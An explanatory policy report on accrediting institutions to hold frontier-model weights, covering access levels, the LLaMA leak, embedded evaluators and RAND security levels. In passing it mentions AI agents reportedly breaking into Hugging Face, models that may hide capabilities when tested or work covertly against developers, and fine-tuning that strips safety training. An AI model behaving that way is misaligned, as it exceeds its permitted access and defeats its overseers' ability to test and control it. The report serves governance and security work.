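# Accrediting institutions to hold the raw weights of frontier AI models: security and governance requirements

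## What it means to give an institution the raw weights

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its weights are the numbers that make it work. The company that trained the model (the developer) normally keeps the weights on its own servers and sells use of the model over the internet. Some outside bodies, such as organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, may want their own copy of the weights. Accreditation would be one way to decide who gets one. A competent body (the accreditor) would assess an institution (the recipient) against stated requirements and, if it met them, accredit it for a limited time. No general scheme of this kind appears to be in force in October 2026, so anyone designing one has to borrow from other fields and learn from cases where developers gave out copies without one.

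### The file and what its holder can do

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time to improve the outputs, and the final weights are saved as a file. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023, had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An institution that has the file, suitable software and specialised chips can run the model without the developer.

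*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system built around it, which includes the user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Ordinary customers use the system and never receive the weights file. An institution that holds the raw weights has the model alone, so its use is not subject to the developer's filters, usage logging or power to close accounts.

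The holder can run the model without limit and unobserved, study its internal workings, and change it. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Much of what makes a commercial model refuse dangerous requests was also trained into the weights, so further training can remove it. WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023, shows how little is needed to modify a model for misuse. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, a freely available model, on data about malware. Hurel and colleagues contrast this kind of change with a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past the safety training. A jailbreak's effect ends with the session, whereas fine-tuning changes the model for everyone who later uses that copy.

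An institution that holds the raw weights can copy them, and nobody can undo that. A developer that discovers abuse through its own interface can close the account and serve every customer a repaired version the next day. Neither measure affects a copy held elsewhere, which is identical to the original and runs without contacting the developer. Takedown notices work against websites, and lawsuits work only against holders the developer can identify. Even a cooperative recipient cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because wiping one does not show that no others exist. Withdrawing accreditation would therefore end an institution's permission to hold the weights without recovering them, so nearly all the protection has to be in place before the transfer.

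### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Much outside work on a model does not require a copy of its weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access for external evaluators, partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

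| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send queries and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; test earlier versions and versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; change how the model selects each next word; see the probabilities behind that choice and the responses of the safety filters | Substantial, such as a detailed account of the developer's own evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
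| AL3, white-box | Read and change activations; see gradients; fine-tune towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing; inspect the safety filters directly | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes between input and output. Gradients measure how the output would change if each number changed slightly. With both, an evaluator can look for behaviour that questioning alone would miss. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within developers' reach today. AL3 was still experimental when they wrote in January 2026, and they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

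AL3, the highest access level, does not include the weights file. An evaluator can send instructions through an interface to the developer's servers, which do the computation and return the activations or gradients. The weights also stay with the developer if the evaluator works on its premises. Giving an institution the file goes beyond AL3, and the developer loses the controls it still has through an interface, where it can log every operation, cap the volume and end the session.

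The distinction between access to a model's internals and possession of its weights is not completely sharp. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, possibly even to recover some of its weights. But an evaluator would need many queries to do that, and the developer can monitor them, whereas an institution that has the weights file only has to copy it.

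Labels for access levels can also be ambiguous about possession. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3, but their AL3 covers full access to read and modify the weights. Two parties could sign an agreement for "AL3 access" and disagree about whether the institution receives the weights file. Any accreditation standard would need to specify possession separately.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

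The best-known attempt to restrict raw weights to approved outsiders failed within about a week. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that too few researchers could study large language models closely, which held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. It offered the models under a noncommercial research licence and said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, to people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and to industrial research laboratories. Applicants used a link in the research paper, and those Meta approved could download the model.

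On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. This was a week after Meta began to receive requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, it was the most powerful model of its type that had been available to the public.

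Meta did not deny the leak. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, its spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. The company also appeared to be sending takedown requests. One user's copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline after Meta complained of copyright infringement, but the torrent was harder to remove.

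How the file leaked remains unclear. Neither Vice nor the two US senators who took up the case identified whose copy it was. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors, compounded by inadequate protections, but do not specify the errors. An approved researcher may have passed the file on, or someone may have gained approval under false pretences.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 (US Senate, 2023). They criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release of LLaMA and said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand, although wide distribution was foreseeable. They also objected to the model itself, because it wrote a message in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. Their questions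 resemble a draft application form for an accreditation scheme. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, which technical and administrative safeguards it had applied, and whether it had considered providing an interface or a restricted environment of its own instead of a download.

VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and the senators acknowledged that full access allows research that closed systems do not. The harm they could document by June was modest: automated conversations on a dating app, and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. Meta reached the opposite conclusion to the senators and later that year released the successor, Llama 2, with its weights and a commercial licence. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had urged this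 inside the company.

Meta decided who could have the model, but its announcement set no conditions on the machines where they would keep it. Approving people without securing their copies did not contain the model. The case does not show how far strict vetting would have helped, because the vetting also seems to have been light. The press release that went with the letter, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), called both the vetting and the safeguards apparently minimal. The Decoder repeated Reddit comments that Meta gave access without much questioning, but these are hearsay. Even strict vetting would not protect a copy on a badly configured server.

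The number of recipients also matters, and Meta did not give one in its announcement. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of losing control of its copy, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any release in which one loss is enough to compromise the weights. An accreditor that assesses each applicant carefully but separately can therefore still approve too many.

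### What accreditation would add

Meta's researchers had an approval and a licence, but neither is accreditation. People often confuse these terms. No authority has defined them for model weights, so the distinctions here follow general usage.

Hurel and colleagues designed their proposed security controls for access under a contract or a memorandum of understanding, with clauses on matters such as data destruction and notice of a breach. A contract does not establish that the recipient can keep its promises. If the recipient breaks them, the developer has a claim for damages, which is worth little once the weights are public.

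A licence grants permission on terms that depend on the holder's willingness to follow them. Meta's terms for Llama used to prohibit military use, as The Intercept (2024) reported, but Chinese university researchers, some of them with ties to the People's Liberation Army, built a model for military use on Llama 2, according to GZERO Media. Meta had released Llama 2 openly, so nobody had vetted these users and nothing had leaked. The episode shows only that licence terms did not restrain people who already had the weights. A government licence, such as an export licence, is backed by public law, and a government could make accreditation a condition of granting one.

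A certificate records that a product, process or management system met a standard when an auditor examined it. Its scope can be narrow. For example, a university might hold a valid information-security certificate that covers its central computing service but not the machines run by the laboratory that wants the weights. In standards work, "accreditation" usually means approving the bodies that issue such certificates, but for model weights it would mean approving the institution that holds them.

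A personal security clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust one individual with secrets. It applies to that person wherever they work, but does not cover the rooms or networks they use.

Accreditation would draw on all of these. A body competent to check the whole arrangement (the purpose, the premises, the machines, the staff and the rules they work under) would make a finding about it, and that finding would expire. Accreditation alone would not oblige a developer to hand over the weights, because that would take a law or an agreement.

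### How access works in 2026

Developers and outsiders currently settle access case by case. Hurel and colleagues reported in May 2026 that there was no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models, that decisions remained "ad hoc" and that security expectations were inconsistent. Their taskforce drew on three workshops and 39 experts, including people from the developers, and Google supported the project. The taskforce covered access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by regulators or law enforcement. This omission matters because government bodies are among the likelier candidates to hold weights.

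Governments have begun to intervene in who gets access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose early recipients themselves. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which companies and entities could have new models, in an article ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it approves releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before the public gets them. This resembles an early accreditation scheme, but accreditation needs requirements that applicants can read. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted on 13 October that the administration had still not published its framework, and that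 outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it ruled out sharing them with foreign governments.

According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the White House asked American developers in late September to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington had reversed itself by 12 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters report on a Telegraph story. The dispute concerned early access to models, which need not involve a copy of the weights. But the stated reason was that Americans should test American models first, and an accreditation based on security alone would not have resolved that objection.

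### The order of an accreditor's decisions

An accreditor would first have to establish whether the institution needs its own copy of the weights. If researchers could do the work equally well through an interface or by visiting the developer's premises, refusing the copy removes the risk without hindering the research. If the institution does need a copy, the accreditor next decides which attackers it must be able to withstand. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for this purpose, SL1 to SL5. That decision determines the requirements for the building, network and machines. The facility's design then determines which staff could reach the weights, and so whom to vet and how closely to supervise them.

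Once those requirements are written down, it is possible to identify which kinds of institution could afford to meet them and which body has both the expertise and the legal authority to judge whether they do. The accreditor works out the rules for granting, inspecting and withdrawing accreditation last, but has to finish them before the weights are transferred. Those rules include who confirms that copies have been deleted, and how.

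## Deciding whether the work needs the weights themselves

An institution that applies for raw weights should first have to show that more limited access would not be enough. It would state the question it wants to answer, list the operations it must perform on the model, and explain which of these operations each more limited form of access would prevent. An accreditor could not check a purpose such as "safety research" because it does not specify any operations.

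A developer may refuse to offer an alternative that would work technically. This is a real problem for the applicant, but a copy of the weights is a poor solution. A developer that won't open an interface is unlikely to hand over the weights, and a government that could force it to hand them over could force it to open the interface instead, at less risk. An accreditor should therefore judge what the work requires and leave the refusal to whoever can order the developer to cooperate.

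### Two studies of what outsiders need

Structured access means using a model through an interface that the developer controls. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what such an interface should offer researchers. They classified the kinds of access, analysed which kinds earlier research had used most, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access researchers needed varied greatly from one area to another. They recommended a "research API", an interface built for researchers rather than customers.

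This finding is a reason to judge an application by the work it describes rather than by the institution's standing. It is a limited guide to which work needs the weights, because published research reflects the access people had. A survey of that research will undercount methods that nobody outside a developer has been able to try.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and others, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, an auditor who only sends queries can try only a limited number of inputs, and the auditor's own biases affect which inputs are chosen. Explanations based only on outputs may also misidentify the causes of a model's behaviour. The paper concludes that a rigorous audit may require white-box access and knowledge of how the developer designed and trained the model.

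An applicant could cite this paper to show that it needs to see a model's internals, but not that it needs its own copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite the same paper to support white-box interfaces, which leave the weights with the developer.

### What each kind of work requires

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities want to know the most a model can do. They need many attempts and a version without refusals or safety filters, which would hide the model's abilities. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one. A customer's usage limit might make that impossible, but the developer can raise the limit.

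Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center, an early tester of GPT-4, which said it could not reliably judge the model's risky capabilities without fine-tuning the final version itself. It could have done this on the developer's servers. Lack of time is often the bigger obstacle. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving testers a copy of the weights would remove the deadline, but the developer could also give them longer access.

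Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. They record activations over many inputs and look for patterns that correlate with a concept or an intention. They then change those activations to test whether the patterns cause the behaviour or only accompany it. This can produce a lot of data. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 activations for every token (a word or part of one), would generate 3.2 megabytes per token at two bytes per activation, or 3.2 terabytes for a million tokens. It makes more sense to run the researchers' code where the model runs and send back only the results.

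An interface also offers only the operations its designers foresaw, whereas interpretability researchers often invent new ones. They may want to study the weights directly, without running the model. They need a machine that has the weights and accepts arbitrary code, but that machine can belong to the developer.

Some testers fine-tune a model to find out how easily a thief could strip out its safety training. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Lermen and others did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, which anyone could download. On a closed model, a tester could use the developer's fine-tuning service if the developer let through harmful training data that it would block for customers. For the test to be realistic, the tester must also be free to choose any training method, as a thief would be. The developer can allow this on its own isolated machines and keep the modified copy,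 which is the most dangerous product of the work.

Classified tests are harder to accommodate. A government laboratory testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may use questions and marking schemes that are themselves secret. It cannot send them to a commercial server or carry them into a company's office. Either the developer runs a facility cleared for secret material, or the model has to be moved to the government's network. The case for giving the laboratory a copy of the weights is stronger if it needs to fine-tune the model on secret data. The model may reproduce that data, so the laboratory would presumably have to treat the modified copy as secret and could not leave it with an uncleared developer.

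Replication becomes difficult when a developer retires a model. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent researchers need continued access to the same version. A developer can provide this by keeping the old version available with its settings and supporting software, but researchers then have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one originally tested. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, would help an inspector check this. The case for a copy outside the company is stronger if the developer may close down or has a reason to obstruct the replication. Even then, one custodian could hold a copy for all researchers, which would keep the number of copies low.

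### Working on weights without holding them

A white-box interface is the easiest of the alternatives to control and the most restrictive. It also lets the developer see every request, which an evaluator may not want because a developer that knows the tests could train its next model to pass them.

A remote research platform gives researchers more freedom by letting them run their own code on machines that hold the weights. The operator releases the results but not the model. Hurel and colleagues list such "no-export environments" among their controls against theft. Someone still has to inspect what leaves, and the inspector may learn how the tests work. A neutral body could run the platform instead of the developer, but it would then hold the weights and need accreditation itself.

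Secure enclaves could in principle hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the researcher. They rely on confidential computing, which uses encryption to keep data unreadable outside the processor. Charnock and colleagues think that such privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. The enclaves they describe also require all parties to be online at the same time.

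Researchers can also visit the developer. Other industries have long managed such visits with temporary accounts, escorts and supervised reading rooms. The developer has to spare staff for this, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may not have enough people with the right experience. The developer also decides what the visitors see and how long they stay.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

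In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to give them "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out terms for this access in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depended on their findings and disclose what access they had received.

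Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. It can examine how Anthropic manages risk, but without the architecture it could probably not do detailed interpretability work.

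Other evaluators have less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

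On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
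|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the selected run and agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
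| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce considers the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has likewise agreed that Apollo may explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

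Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that METR's agreed scope is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

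Goodfire's role is relevant to the test of need, whether or not Goodfire is considered independent. Under this arrangement, outside interpretability researchers would study the internals of a closed model on the developer's premises. An applicant might otherwise request a copy of the weights for this kind of work.

A copy of the weights would free an evaluator from OpenAI's timetable and list of approved contacts, but it would not include training records, monitoring logs or the staff's knowledge. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and that some arise during internal use, long before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones, the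 three outsiders who investigated had only six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time and more people would have helped them, but the weights would have made little difference.

Poor terms for embedded evaluators are therefore mostly a reason to improve those terms rather than to give them the weights. An evaluator has a reason to hold the weights itself when it cannot trust the machines the developer runs the model on, for instance because it suspects the developer of substituting a safer version.

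### RUSI's access–risk matrix

An accreditor also has to weigh the risk each form of access adds. The access–risk matrix by Hurel and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to rate that risk among the works discussed here. They developed it in their taskforce's three workshops, took comments between sessions, and had participants and other specialists review drafts in early 2026.

A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary mechanism for an attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully but is not the main mechanism, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for queries and for work on internals:

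| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
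| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access, the power to change a model's internals, carries the highest risk, which fits the concern about modified copies. But the row for reading internals covers both activations and weights, so the "high" rating for theft applies equally to an evaluator who views selected activations on the developer's server and to one who can read the whole weight file. The rating doesn't help an accreditor choose between those two arrangements.

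The ratings are not probabilities and do not measure the damage an attack would do, so adding them up or setting a pass mark would be a mistake. Each cell has a single rating and does not show how far the experts disagreed. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical and few incidents are public. They also count the access types inconsistently, with six in the summary, seven in the text and eight in the matrix.

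The experts also had interests in the result. Developers have reason to stress the dangers of outside access and evaluators to play them down, and Google, which supported the project, is a developer. The workshops may have balanced these pressures, but the published ratings do not show whether they did. The matrix also leaves out government regulators, the bodies most likely to have classified tests.

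It is still useful as a checklist. Two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026 show that the row on stolen logins describes a real threat. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Storing a frontier model's weights on those systems would have made METR a far more valuable target.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

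Anyone can download an open-weight model, so outside researchers already have raw weights to study, and much of the work described above began with these models. Charnock and colleagues surveyed research on open-weight models to find out what deeper access to closed models might offer. An open model is usually enough to develop a method, train students or establish that a type of attack is possible. An accreditor should refuse applications to hold a closed model's weights for those purposes.

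The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so they cannot replace closed models in work on abilities they lack. How much this matters depends on how long the lag is and how urgent the work is. Suppose open models reach the relevant ability nine months after closed ones. A group that needs a year to build its tools could start on a weaker open model and finish on one comparable to today's closed models, but a government deciding whether a model is safe to release next month could not wait. The lag may differ between abilities, so the accreditor should compare models on the ability under study rather than by a general ranking.

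Results from an open model may not hold for a closed one, even if the two are equally capable. Two models can reach the same test score with different architectures, training data and safety training. A tool that detects deception from one model's activations won't necessarily work on the other, because the same position in the network can represent something different. Findings of danger carry over better than findings of safety. If fine-tuning cheaply removes an open model's safeguards, testers have good reason to try it on the closed model, but if it fails on the open model, they have learned little about the closed one.

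Some questions can't be answered by studying a substitute model. Apollo Research wants to know whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to subvert their controls, and answering that requires OpenAI's own models and training records. The availability of open-weight models is enough reason to reject applications to study methods, but not applications to study a particular model.

### Three sample applications

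The following applications are invented. A university group asks for the weights of the newest frontier model to develop a new way of detecting deception, and says that results on older models will not impress reviewers. The accreditor refuses because the method does not yet exist and the group has named no property of this model that it wants to measure. The group can build and debug the method on an open-weight model. If the method works, it can apply to try it on the closed model through an interface.

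An evaluation nonprofit wants to know whether the same model hides its hacking skills when it recognises a test. It must run tens of thousands of trials without safety filters, fine-tune the model on its own data, and read and change activations. It asks for a copy of the weights because its last project had only five days of access and a low usage limit. The developer can do all of this on its own servers, so the accreditor refuses the copy and recommends a white-box interface for three months, with a fixed version of the model, a higher usage limit and the right to publish what the developer refused to allow. The nonprofit objects that the developer will see its test questions. The accreditor accepts this concern and recommends holding back some of the questions until the last week, when the developer can no longer change the version being tested.

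A government laboratory wants to test whether a frontier model, fine-tuned on classified records, could help a hostile state design a nuclear weapon. The law forbids the laboratory to move the records off its own network. The developer tells the accreditor that it has no facility cleared for such material. Using a secure enclave on the developer's servers would still mean moving the records off the laboratory's network. Testing an open-weight model instead would not help, because the government wants to know about this model before its release. The laboratory would also have to keep the fine-tuned version, which may contain secrets. The accreditor therefore finds that the work needs a copy of the weights, and limits the finding to one version of the model and the period of the tests.

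## Setting the security level a recipient must reach

The government laboratory in the last example has shown that it needs a copy of the weights, but not that it can keep the copy safe. No building or network stops every thief, so an accreditor has to decide which thieves this model must be protected from before it can say what protection is enough.

### RAND's attackers and levels

The usual vocabulary comes from RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the matching category. RAND wrote the levels for developers, but one of the settings it considered is a separate organisation running the model on its own premises, which is the position of a recipient. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic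 Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprint the full definitions of the attackers:

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
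| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state help such as legal cover |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level, than for SL3. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop its attackers, while a system at SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

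To derive the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. For each one, the experts scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. For example, eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so an institution needs the specific defences against them only if it must withstand states. RAND then adjusted the lists of countermeasures over several rounds of consultation, because defences interact and any one of them may fail.

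An accreditor can treat SL3 as a reasonably tested body of practice, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement, because many state attacks never become known.

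AI is also changing what attackers can do with a given budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises that people had struggled with even with AI assistance. When the researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a programming agent, it solved each in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Exercises are easier than a defended network, so this does not prove that an amateur can now steal weights from an SL2 institution. But the 2024 definitions categorize attackers by headcount and money, so an accreditor that relies on them should check regularly whether a $10,000 attacker can now do what used to cost $1 million.

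RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so an accreditor could not simply turn them into a checklist. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 chapter by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, explains that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but are less adaptable, go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For model weights, the principle would be that the institution must withstand a specified attacker, and RAND's measures would be the default way to meet it. An applicant could propose a different measure if it showed that the measure stops the same attacker.

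### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

For most frontier models, the choice is among SL3, SL4 and SL5. SL2 is mainly good ordinary practice and does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Dedicated devices under central control | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no connection to the outside world |
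| Use | Software interfaces that make copying hard | Specialised hardware at every external interface; confidential computing where available | Supervision of everyone with access |
| Testing | An elite outside team that sees the design and code | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies; repeated attempts to extract the weights | An active search for flaws nobody has yet reported |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

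At SL3 and above, even authorised staff work with the weights only through an interface that limits copying. The institution would hold the raw weights, but most of its researchers could not open the file. It would therefore lose part of the freedom that led it to ask for a copy. An applicant that wants every researcher to handle the file directly is in effect asking to work below SL3.

SL4 is less convenient to work under than SL3. RAND assumes that a state may be able to exploit many unreported software flaws, so at critical points it wants hardware to enforce the limits rather than software alone. A university department could probably adopt many of the SL3 measures with money and determination, but SL4 would change how it buys equipment, whom it hires and how fast it can work.

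SL5 was not attainable in 2024, according to RAND. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues aim in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029. A facility that only runs finished models may be feasible sooner than one that supports research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for such a facility, but the design's limited connectivity and fixed software would suit a fixed series of tests better than interpretability research that needs new code every day.

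### Matching the level to the model

RAND does not prescribe a security level for any particular model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this kind of framework as conditional, in that it sets out the measures an organisation will probably need if it wants to protect something from a given attacker. The accreditor still has to decide which attacker the recipient must protect against.

A model's dangerous capabilities are the best guide to the security level a recipient must reach, because they determine who would gain from stealing the model. Terrorists would gain a great deal from a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, while a state with its own weapons laboratories might gain little, so SL3 is a sensible minimum. A model that finds large numbers of unknown software flaws would interest intelligence agencies, which points to SL4. If a model could do most of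 the work of AI research, a rival state might make stealing it a national priority. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to having such a model as a primary use case for SL5. A model with several of these capabilities needs the highest level that any of them requires.

The accreditor should assess the version of the model that the institution will hold. A version without safety training, or one the recipient has fine-tuned for a dangerous task, may need a higher security level than the product the developer sells.

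A thief gains little from a model that is no better than one anybody can download. RAND notes that protecting individual copies has no value once a model is public. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice similarly exempts developers from its security commitment for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one openly downloadable model. Accreditation should again compare models on the specific ability, here the dangerous one, rather than on general rank.

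A stolen copy loses value over time because open models eventually catch up, but a short remaining lead is a poor reason to set a low requirement at the start. An OC5 operation takes years, but it can still threaten a copy with nine months of lead left because a state can begin before the weights arrive. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and an intruder who is already there when the weights arrive does not need much more time. A short lead is a reason to schedule a review, at which the accreditor can relax the requirement if an open model has caught up.

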